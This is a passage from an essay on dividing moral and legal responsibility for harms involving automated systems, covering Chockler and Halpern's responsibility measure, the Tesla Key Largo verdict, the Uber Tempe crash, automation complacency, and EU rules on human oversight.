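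De Jong's worry also assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, so that each person's portion gets smaller as more people are involved. A measure by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, shows why this need not be so. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what she did. Her score is 0 if her action was not a cause of the outcome at all.

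They explain this with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of his six voters could have made him lose by switching. No other vote has to change first, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before one more voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

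In the car example, suppose the dirty camera would have hidden the cyclist from even the best software, and the supplier's software would have missed the cyclist even with a clean camera. Cleaning the camera would have prevented the crash only if the software had also been better, and vice versa, so the owner and the supplier each score 1/2.

Suppose instead that the software would have recognised the cyclist if the camera had been clean, that better software would have coped with the dirt, and that the monitor could have stopped the car in time. Each person could then have prevented the crash alone, so each scores 1.

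| Case | Degree of responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures, either of which is enough | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Three failures, all of them needed | 1 each | 3 |
| A candidate wins 11–0 | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | 11/6, or about 1.8 |
| A candidate wins 6–5 | 1 for each of his 6 voters | 6 |

On this measure, total responsibility can grow as more people become involved. Whether each person's responsibility shrinks depends on how their mistakes combine. If ten inspectors check a car and any one of them could have kept it off the road, the crash required all ten to fail, so each of them scores 1, however many inspectors are added. Individual scores fall when people create separate dangers that could each have caused the crash, because it would have happened even without any one person's mistake.

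The total can even be less than 1. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone breaks it just before Billy's would have. Billy scores 0 because his stone never hit the bottle. Suzy's score depends on which facts we hold fixed. In one version of the model she scores only 1/2, because the bottle would have survived without her throw only if Billy hadn't thrown either. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, she scores 1.

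The scores do not measure moral blame. If two people each put a fatal dose of poison in someone's tea, each scores 1/2, but this does not make either of them only half as guilty as a lone poisoner. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of the scores, and say that moral judgements seem to need both.

They do add a measure of "blame", which takes account of what a person believed before she acted. Her degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility, which we calculate by multiplying her degree of responsibility in each situation she considered possible by the probability she gave that situation, and adding the results. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and one of them, without knowing it, has the only live bullet. He has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one-in-ten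 chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If the car's owner thought there was a 2 per cent chance that a dirty camera would make the difference between a fatal crash and a safe trip, her degree of blame is 0.02. If it never occurred to her that a dirty camera was dangerous, her degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest that in court it may matter more what a person should have believed, and the owner had seen the message for a week. The degree of blame also doesn't reflect whether the risk was worth taking. A surgeon who accepts a 2 per cent chance of killing a patient to save her life has the same degree of blame as the owner, but may have done nothing wrong.

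Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility seems to capture something about how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The measure predicted how people assigned responsibility to group members better than a simple test of whether each member could have changed the result.

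### Decisions that nobody supported

Philosophers call it a responsibility void when a group decides something but none of its members is responsible for the decision. The directors of the radiologist's software firm came close to this, but one of them wanted to release the update. To get a decision that nobody supports, we need a third condition. Suppose three of the car maker's managers are deciding whether its cars may drive in heavy rain. They agree to allow it if and only if the sensors, the brakes and the remote monitoring are all good enough, and they vote on each condition separately.

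| | Sensors good enough? | Brakes good enough? | Monitoring good enough? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three managers oppose driving in heavy rain, but each condition for allowing it passes by two votes to one, so the company allows it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a similar vote on cutting employees' pay. Each voter can cite her own consistent votes and deny responsibility for the pay cut.

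Duijf and Van De Putte describe a dispute about whether such cases contain voids. List and Pettit think they can. Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that they don't, provided that the voters can vote untruthfully. Manager A thinks the sensors are good enough, but she could have kept the cars off the road by voting against the sensors anyway, because that condition would then have failed. However, she might not have known how the others would vote, and it seems harsh to blame someone for giving an honest opinion about sensors.

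A simpler reason to doubt that the managers are blameless is that they could have asked one another whether anyone wanted the cars to drive in heavy rain. If they knew that lives depended on the answer, they were careless to let a voting rule decide without looking at the result. People who judge the conditions separately and never meet have a better excuse. If one firm approves the sensors, another the brakes and a third the monitoring, nobody may notice that all three have doubts about the car as a whole.

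Braham and van Hees later connected voids with a different problem, fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they prove that in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. In the cyclist's case, the supplier might be responsible for the failure to recognise the cyclist and the monitor for the failure to stop the car, while no one is responsible for the death as a whole. This is close to de Jong's complaint that we cannot tell who is responsible for what. But fragmentation is less troubling than a void, because the cyclist's family still has someone to blame for each thing that went wrong.

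More recent proofs also suggest that keeping responsibility clear requires leaving the decision to one person. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a gap as a set of outcomes for which no single agent is individually responsible. It concludes that, with perfect information, a procedure has no such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which selects one person who then chooses among all the options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) concludes that a procedure must also be an elected dictatorship if it never allows diffusion, in which several people share responsibility for the same outcome. When there are only two people, one of them must simply be a dictator.

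The car maker could create an elected dictator by having its managers choose one engineer to decide whether cars may drive in heavy rain. The family would then know whom to ask about that decision, but no one could overrule the engineer if she got it wrong. The proofs also use "gap" more broadly than Matthias did. If two people share the blame for a crash that neither could have prevented alone, there is still a gap in the formal sense.

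### How a Florida jury divided a crash

Courts have to divide responsibility even though philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025), the couple had been standing at the side of the road.

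In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to make sure they paid attention. They also objected to the name "Autopilot", which critics have long said misleads people about what the system can do.

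De Jong thought this kind of division very difficult. The driver and the company were not jointly in charge of the trip, but the jury still gave each a share for its own failings. The percentages had to add up to 100 because the jury was dividing damages. If either McGee's attention or a better design from Tesla would have prevented the crash, both score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The jury's percentages don't contradict this, since they set how much each should pay.

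The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla had to pay about $43 million of it, in line with its 33 per cent share of the responsibility. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages to punish it for its own conduct. McGee's larger share of responsibility did not reduce that amount.

The amount a company pays is also a poor guide to how much it is to blame, because the same percentages of fault can lead to very different payments. Marquette University Law School points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. If McGee had been the victim, he would have received nothing from Tesla under the rules in most US states, because he was mostly at fault, even though the car's design would have been the same.

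Tesla denies any fault, saying that McGee accepted responsibility "from day one". A driver can accept his own responsibility without removing anyone else's, so this does little to clear Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, joined by other business groups, makes a better argument in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. The brief argues that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It adds that some of the features the plaintiffs wanted could themselves be dangerous, because a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane might brake for nothing and be hit from behind.

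If no reasonable design would have made a difference, Tesla's design choices did not cause the death or the injuries, and its degree of responsibility would be 0. But the fact that no other company sold such a car in 2019 doesn't show that Tesla couldn't have built one. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs argued in September 2026 that the verdict should stand because Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

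### Compensation without blame

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

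The cyclist's family could use such rules without finding out who should have read the supplier's manual. They might claim against the maker for selling a defective car and against the supplier for its defective software. For them, this removes much of the practical difficulty of many hands. But they would not learn from a payment whether anyone had wronged the cyclist. De Jong says it is easier to settle who will pay than who deserves blame. She adds that if we then try to give everyone involved a suitable portion of blame, we lose the advantage of strict liability, because we have to investigate them all.

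In practice, payment is not fully separate from blame. One test that Florida courts use for a defective product is whether the maker could have reduced the foreseeable risks with a reasonable alternative design. A maker that could have done so has often been careless too, though a court need not find that it was. Some product liability laws also excuse the maker from liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the knowledge of the time.

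The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to bring claims based on fault. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims who claim that someone was careless must therefore rely mainly on national law.

### Sharing responsibility in advance

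Buddeberg thinks philosophers and lawyers focus too much on who is liable after something goes wrong. She argues that people also share a forward-looking responsibility to examine how AI is developed and used, discuss it with those it affects, and change unjust rules. This is different from agreeing in advance how to divide the blame, for example by assigning the maker 60 per cent of it for any crash.

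She draws partly on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for finding problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. This applies to the ten suppliers whose components were safe separately but dangerous together. Before the car went on sale, somebody should have noticed that nobody was assessing the combined risk. On this view, people can be blamed for failing to assign that task, even if everyone did their assigned work.

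Buddeberg also uses the work of Iris Marion Young, a political theorist who wrote about sweatshops. Young observed that if we think only about individual liability, people can excuse themselves by saying they didn't know enough, were working for someone else, or were powerless. The monitor could offer all three excuses, because he didn't know about the software's weakness, his employer told him to watch forty cars, and he couldn't have changed either fact. Young argues that everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares responsibility for improving it, to a degree that depends on their position and power. The monitor might complain to his employer, for instance, while the maker could redesign the whole arrangement.

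On this view, even the victims of an unjust system share responsibility for changing it. Buddeberg applies this to the people who label data for AI companies, often for very low pay and on short contracts. Such a worker might have labelled the pictures used to train the car's software to recognise cyclists. If she made a mistake at the end of an exhausting shift, it would usually be unfair to blame her for the death. She may still have reason to join other workers in demanding better conditions, though she will probably need help from people with more power.

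Giving a duty to everyone has a weakness, because each person can leave it to the others. The problem of many hands then returns at an earlier stage, when people should be assigning tasks. Buddeberg recognises that many people will probably follow their own interests instead, and she welcomes institutions such as the European AI Office that can take on part of the work. A regulator could require the maker, before it sells any cars, to name the person who decides what weather the car may drive in and who must read every supplier's warnings. If that person still did not read the appendix about heavy rain, the cyclist's family would know whom to ask for an explanation.

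## Whether the supervising human has real control

A company can assign someone to stop its cars without giving them the means to do it. The monitor in the cyclist's case could order any of his forty cars to halt, but he was busy with another car when the warning came. On paper, he fits Nyholm's premise that people supervise these machines and can stop them, but whether that makes him responsible depends on what "can stop" means.

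### Authority, time and knowledge

A supervisor needs the authority to intervene, enough time to do so, and some way of knowing when she should. She can have any of these without the others.

Suppose a hospital puts a nurse in charge of an automatic drug pump but lets only doctors switch it off. She has a duty without the authority to carry it out. Douer and Meyer (2018) call this a "responsibility-authority double bind" in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The person monitoring the cars had the authority but not the time, because he could attend to only one car at once. The radiologist who dismissed a faint shadow had the authority to order a second scan and plenty of time to do so, but she had no way to tell that this was one of the cases in which the software was wrong.

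A manager can give a supervisor authority by writing a rule. It is harder to give the supervisor enough time and knowledge, because these depend on how fast the machine works, how many machines one person watches, what the screen shows and how tired the person is.

In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on civilian deaths in war, Devitt (2022) relies on the familiar conditions of knowledge, control and freedom for holding someone responsible. She adds that people with poor information are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from getting better information. That exception matters for the Uber crash in Tempe because the supervisor was watching television.

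### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account of the crash. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was on its second lap of a test route. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

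| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other"; the software plans a path around the object | Looking down |
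| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never calculated that something was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

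The designers had built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow down gently, because the designers had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe.

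Vasquez had the authority to intervene and could take control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. She probably also had enough time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg clearly visible under the street lights, and it needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. An operator who was watching would therefore have had nearly two seconds to notice her and react. The NTSB put the available time at two to four seconds, depending on when an attentive operator would first have seen Herzberg, and concluded that such an operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

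The alarm before the crash came too late to help Vasquez, giving her only a fifth of a second to react. Earlier on the same trip, she had taken the wheel three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to disengage. She could therefore have intervened in time only if she had seen the danger herself.

Even for someone who was watching, the task was harder than ordinary driving. A driver who sees a woman in the road can simply brake, but a supervisor must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. The tablet in front of Vasquez showed the route and the car's movement, so it would not have told her that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. If an operator with that experience waited one second for the car to react, she would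 use half the time she had.

But Vasquez was often not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show she had not touched it.

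### Why supervisors stop watching

Researchers call inadequate monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control, plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 and to a crash in California in January 2018. People are more likely to miss failures when the system seldom fails, and complex tasks make this worse.

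This effect was known before cars were automated. Devitt describes how British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch, and how psychologists have studied this decline in vigilance since the Second World War.

As engineers make a car more reliable, its supervisor has less reason to doubt it and less practice in taking over. Her control therefore weakens even though nobody has reduced her authority, which is awkward for the team argument. She would stay alert in a car that failed every ten minutes, but no one should put such a car on the road. If the car fails only once a year, it may be much safer overall, but she is more likely to be looking elsewhere when it does.

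Automation bias is a related problem in which people rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who fails to look, a biased one may look carefully and still accept the wrong answer, as the radiologist did. Devitt thinks language models could make this worse in military planning, because they present their conclusions with fluent reasons and arguments. She cites research suggesting that people are more easily influenced by information that fits the way they think, even when the system behind it has serious limits. Explanations don't always help, since they can add mental work without improving decisions. An officer who disagrees with such a system may have to choose between trusting advice she can't check and rejecting advice that may be better than her own judgment.

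None of this fully excuses Vasquez. Some loss of attention is involuntary, and it would be unfair to blame an operator whose mind wandered for two seconds after an hour of uneventful driving, but Vasquez chose to start a television show. The NTSB describes her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because the car's reliability made it tempting to watch the show, and she gave in although she knew that her job was to watch the road.

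### What Uber had decided

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. That autumn the company gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier. The change let Uber run more cars, but the only person watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if she took out her phone.

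Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. But Uber's system did not brake as hard as Volvo's in an emergency. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have performed worse in reality, though a British testing centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy got broadly similar results.

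Uber could have discovered that its operators were not watching. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video unless someone reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the videos of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

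Uber also knew about the kind of hazard that killed Herzberg. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators to look out for them. But it had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Arizona did not require the company to apply for permission to test a car with an operator inside.

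The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the state's insufficient oversight. These findings concern causes, since by law the agency does not assign fault or liability.

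### Moral crumple zones

In September 2020, Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*), and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

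Devitt points out that the criminal case ended without holding anyone liable for the design of the car's perception and safety systems. Her statement that the judge found Vasquez entirely to blame overstates what happened, because Vasquez accepted a plea agreement. Unlike the jury in the Key Largo case, which divided responsibility between a driver and Tesla, the court did not have to decide how her fault compared with Uber's.

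The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

Vasquez is a common example of this, but she fits the definition only partly. She could probably have prevented the crash by doing her job, so she had more than a little control over what happened. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal asks whether she, or anyone, could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That would be an unreasonable expectation, but her job didn't require it. She had only an instant to respond because she had been looking down for the previous five seconds.

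A more conscientious operator in the same seat might notice a stopped school bus, which Uber wants its operators to record, and touch the tablet as soon as the road ahead seems clear. She might then look up to find Herzberg one second away. She would have done what Uber asked, on a tablet it had given her in place of a colleague, while the car's software withheld both braking and a warning. If prosecutors charged only her, she would be a moral crumple zone in the full sense.

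Vasquez deserves blame for watching television, but the Uber decisions that would have made the other operator helpless also left Herzberg with no protection when Vasquez looked away. Blaming Vasquez does not excuse those decisions. If people stop asking about Uber once she has pleaded guilty, she has unfairly served as a crumple zone, even though she was at fault.

### Good soldiers in bad positions

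Armies often blame civilian deaths on a few bad apples. Devitt extends the metaphor. Bad apples kill civilians deliberately. Mad apples have lost the capacity to make sound decisions, perhaps under the strain of combat. "Cooked" apples are good soldiers whose superiors put them in a position where they cannot decide well. Other people then blame them unfairly, or they blame themselves.

Suppose an intelligence analyst must approve air strikes. Software combines thermal images, phone locations and records of past movements, and reports that the men meeting in a farmhouse are planning an attack. The analyst has the authority to refuse the strike. She has four minutes to decide, which is enough to read the report but not to check the data behind it. If the men turn out to be a wedding party, investigators will find that she approved the strike.

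Devitt would count the analyst as "cooked", and the conditions for blame support this. The analyst did not understand the situation and, unlike Vasquez, the Uber operator, she did nothing to keep herself ignorant. This weakens Devitt's comparison of soldiers to Vasquez. The soldiers Devitt worries about have a much stronger claim to be excused, because they mostly follow their employer's rules, while Vasquez broke hers.

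Devitt's larger point is about deaths that commanders treat as accidents although their own choices made them likely. She takes this from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from harm that planners foresee and accept as a military necessity, and from systemic harm, which results from an army's rules, training and procedures. If the army gives every analyst four minutes and several approve strikes on the wrong people, the mistakes are systemic, and replacing the analysts would not prevent more of them.

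Devitt does not rule out giving soldiers such software. She cites a study by the Center for Naval Analyses of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. It suggested that AI could warn operators that civilians had moved into a target area, that the scene had changed since an earlier estimate, or that a vehicle was not the one intelligence officers had been tracking. Such warnings would give operators more control by showing them when to refuse. The same software could also weaken their control if it only gave them reasons to approve. To find out which is happening, Devitt proposes that armies interview operators about how responsible they feel for particular decisions, and assess the psychological risks of working with AI as they would other workplace risks.

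### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer, who are engineers, have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to the decisions she makes with a machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x. If a border guard searches half the cars and waves the rest through, the entropy of her decision is 1 bit. If she searches every car, the entropy is 0, because we know in advance what she will do.

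Suppose software advises the guard whether to search each car, and she has the final word. Her share of causal responsibility is

H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is her action and Y is the software's advice. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains once we know the advice. If the advice tells us exactly what she will do, her share is 0. If it tells us nothing, her share is 1.

Assume that the software recommends a search half of the time. If the guard always follows it, nothing remains uncertain once we know its advice, so her share is 0/1 = 0. Now suppose that she departs from the advice at random in 10 per cent of cases. The remaining uncertainty is

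−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

She still searches half of all cars, so H(X) is 1 and her share is about 0.47. The formula also gives answers for stranger guards:

| What the guard does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 |
| Departs from it at random 10 per cent of the time | About 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

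Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model in which a weapon classifies objects as targets or as things it should not attack, and a person decides whether to fire. They assume the person is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information of her own. Her share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. If they are equally good, her share is about 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are inaccurate, since poor advice gives her less reason to change her mind.

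Her share of responsibility can rise again if she and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. For example, if she considers killing a civilian a far worse mistake than the designers did, she will overrule even an accurate machine more often. The calculation gives the same result whether the weapon needs her approval to fire or fires unless she stops it, but only because the model leaves out time. In a real battle, an officer who has two seconds to cancel an attack is in a much worse position than one whose weapon waits for her approval.

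These figures come from a mathematical model, and Douer and Meyer say that researchers still need to compare it with what people do. But the model suggests that a government can require a human "in the loop" and still end up with someone who makes almost no difference. Douer and Meyer worry that such a person may face legal liability and blame herself for outcomes she hardly influenced.

A guard with a low share can still be to blame. The share measures how unpredictable her actions are once the software's advice is known, so the guard who always does the opposite of what it recommends has a share of 0, although she is plainly to blame if the software was right and she knew it. The guard who tosses a coin has a share of 1, but nobody would call her morally the most responsible of the four.

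The share also doesn't distinguish a supervisor who is unable to check the advice from one who never bothers. Two officials who approve every recommendation both have a share of 0, even if one has only the information the software provides and the other has a full file on each case but never opens it. Only the second is negligent. An average over many decisions also doesn't settle who is to blame for a particular one. If a guard follows the advice 999 times and then searches one traveller's car out of spite, her share is about 0.01, but she is fully to blame for that search.

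Douer and Meyer recognise much of this. They distinguish causal responsibility from role, legal liability and moral responsibility, and offer the measure mainly to help designers compare systems before anyone uses them. That is a good use for it. If the calculation shows that an operator's share of causal responsibility will be near 0, the company should not later describe her as the person in control.

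### Control without a hand on the wheel

A defender of the team argument can accept that many supervisors have little control and argue that other people are responsible. Somebody decided that one person should watch forty cars, or that an analyst should have four minutes. If the job was impossible to do, the people who designed and staffed it are responsible for relying on it.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that an automated driving system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold her morally responsible for its behaviour. The "system" here includes drivers, companies and traffic rules as well as the car.

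Neither condition requires anyone to be steering. A car that reliably stops for pedestrians tracks a reason that its passengers, its makers and the public share, even if everyone in it is asleep. A traffic authority's reasons can also matter, even though it doesn't operate the car.

Uber's car did badly on tracking. Everyone involved had reason to want the car to avoid a woman in the road, but the software did not predict that a person would cross there. The one-second delay did respond to a human reason, the wish to avoid needless emergency braking, but gave it too much weight.

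Tracing is more complicated. Vasquez had passed her training and knew she was supposed to take over, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor in the crash. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues also say that designers should match a system to the mental capacities of its users, and Uber's arrangement required long periods of close attention that few people can sustain. Its managers were better placed to see this than any single operator and can't plausibly say they had no way of knowing, because they had the videos, the list of people they had dismissed for using phones, and decades of published research on vigilance.

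This is a good reply to the objection that the supervisor lacked control, because it concerns earlier decisions, when people had months to think, rather than the moment of the crash. Military lawyers reason in a similar way. Devitt discusses one view that a commander keeps meaningful control of a weapon by understanding its limits, restricting where and for how long it operates, and arranging closer supervision where many civilians live. The commander can do all this before the weapon is in the air.

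The people who created the supervisor's role are to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that the supervisor could not do the job. Uber's managers had ample warning, but the first company to use a new kind of machine may not. Vasquez is still to blame, even though Uber is too.

This theory also conflicts with Douer and Meyer, who assume that control is meaningful only if the person has some causal share in the outcome. Volvo's emergency brakes act without input from the driver. Switching them on reduces her contribution but makes the car better at doing what she and everyone else wants. The tracking condition is the better guide in this case, because the person was in the car to protect people like Herzberg, and giving that person more influence would defeat the purpose if it made people like Herzberg less safe.

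Uber's changes after the crash combined both approaches. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and limited its tests to 25 mph. At that speed, with the same brakes on the same road, the car would stop in about 1.2 seconds instead of 2.1, which gives the person in the driver's seat more time to react.

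### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has turned part of this into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The people who do the overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

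- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

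These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes and leaves detailed rules for cars to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 will not directly govern either of Nyholm's main examples.

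The article covers authority and knowledge quite thoroughly but says less about time. A stop button formally meets the requirement even if the person who has it must watch too many systems to press it in time, though a regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is also weak by itself. Uber's operators knew the rule against phones, but some still used them while driving. A recruiter who has learned about automation bias may still accept every ranking if her employer expects her to review three hundred applications a day. If she wrongly rejects someone, the employer should have to explain how it expected her to notice the mistake.

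## How people assign blame within human–machine teams

People often want someone punished for a harm before anyone has established who had control over it. As Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), machines will increasingly cause harms for which nobody deserves the punishment that people want. Psychologists can test his claims about how people react, but not his claims about what people deserve.

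### The retribution-gap argument

Danaher sets out his argument in six steps. Lightly reworded, they are:

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When an agent causes harm, people want to blame and punish that agent, or someone responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to. | Psychological, plus a report of what philosophers believe |
| 2 | As robots do more, they will cause more harm. | A prediction about robots |
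| 3 | So people will want to blame and punish robots, or those who make them. | Psychological |
| 4 | Neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. | Moral |
| 5 | If people want someone punished and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap. | A definition |
| 6 | So more robots will bring retribution gaps. | Psychological and moral |

In support of step 1, Danaher points out that people tend to see agents behind events even when there are none. Punishment seems to exist in every human society, and in experiments people will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. They tend to fit the punishment to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the person was. Some say they favour deterrence but still punish according to what the person deserves.

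In a draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen call this evidence mixed, because psychologists such as Fiery Cushman have gathered much data suggesting that punishment serves social purposes. They add that a theory of who deserves punishment may not fully apply to blame.

Step 2 could be true even if robots are safer than people. If automated cars replaced all human drivers and halved the number of deaths, every remaining death would involve a robot, and the number of deaths without an obvious culprit might still rise.

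The moral claim is in step 4. Danaher doubts that robots can have the beliefs and intentions that deserved punishment requires. Like Matthias, he would often excuse the robots' makers, because makers can't foresee what a learning machine will do. Any blame left over may be small compared with the harm. He thinks makers can still be to blame, but that it becomes harder to blame them as robots become more autonomous.

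Danaher also sets a high standard for retributive blame. A person must have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it or been grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Even if the team argument is correct and some people are to blame for the cyclist's death, none of them deserves the prison sentence that the family may want if they were merely careless.

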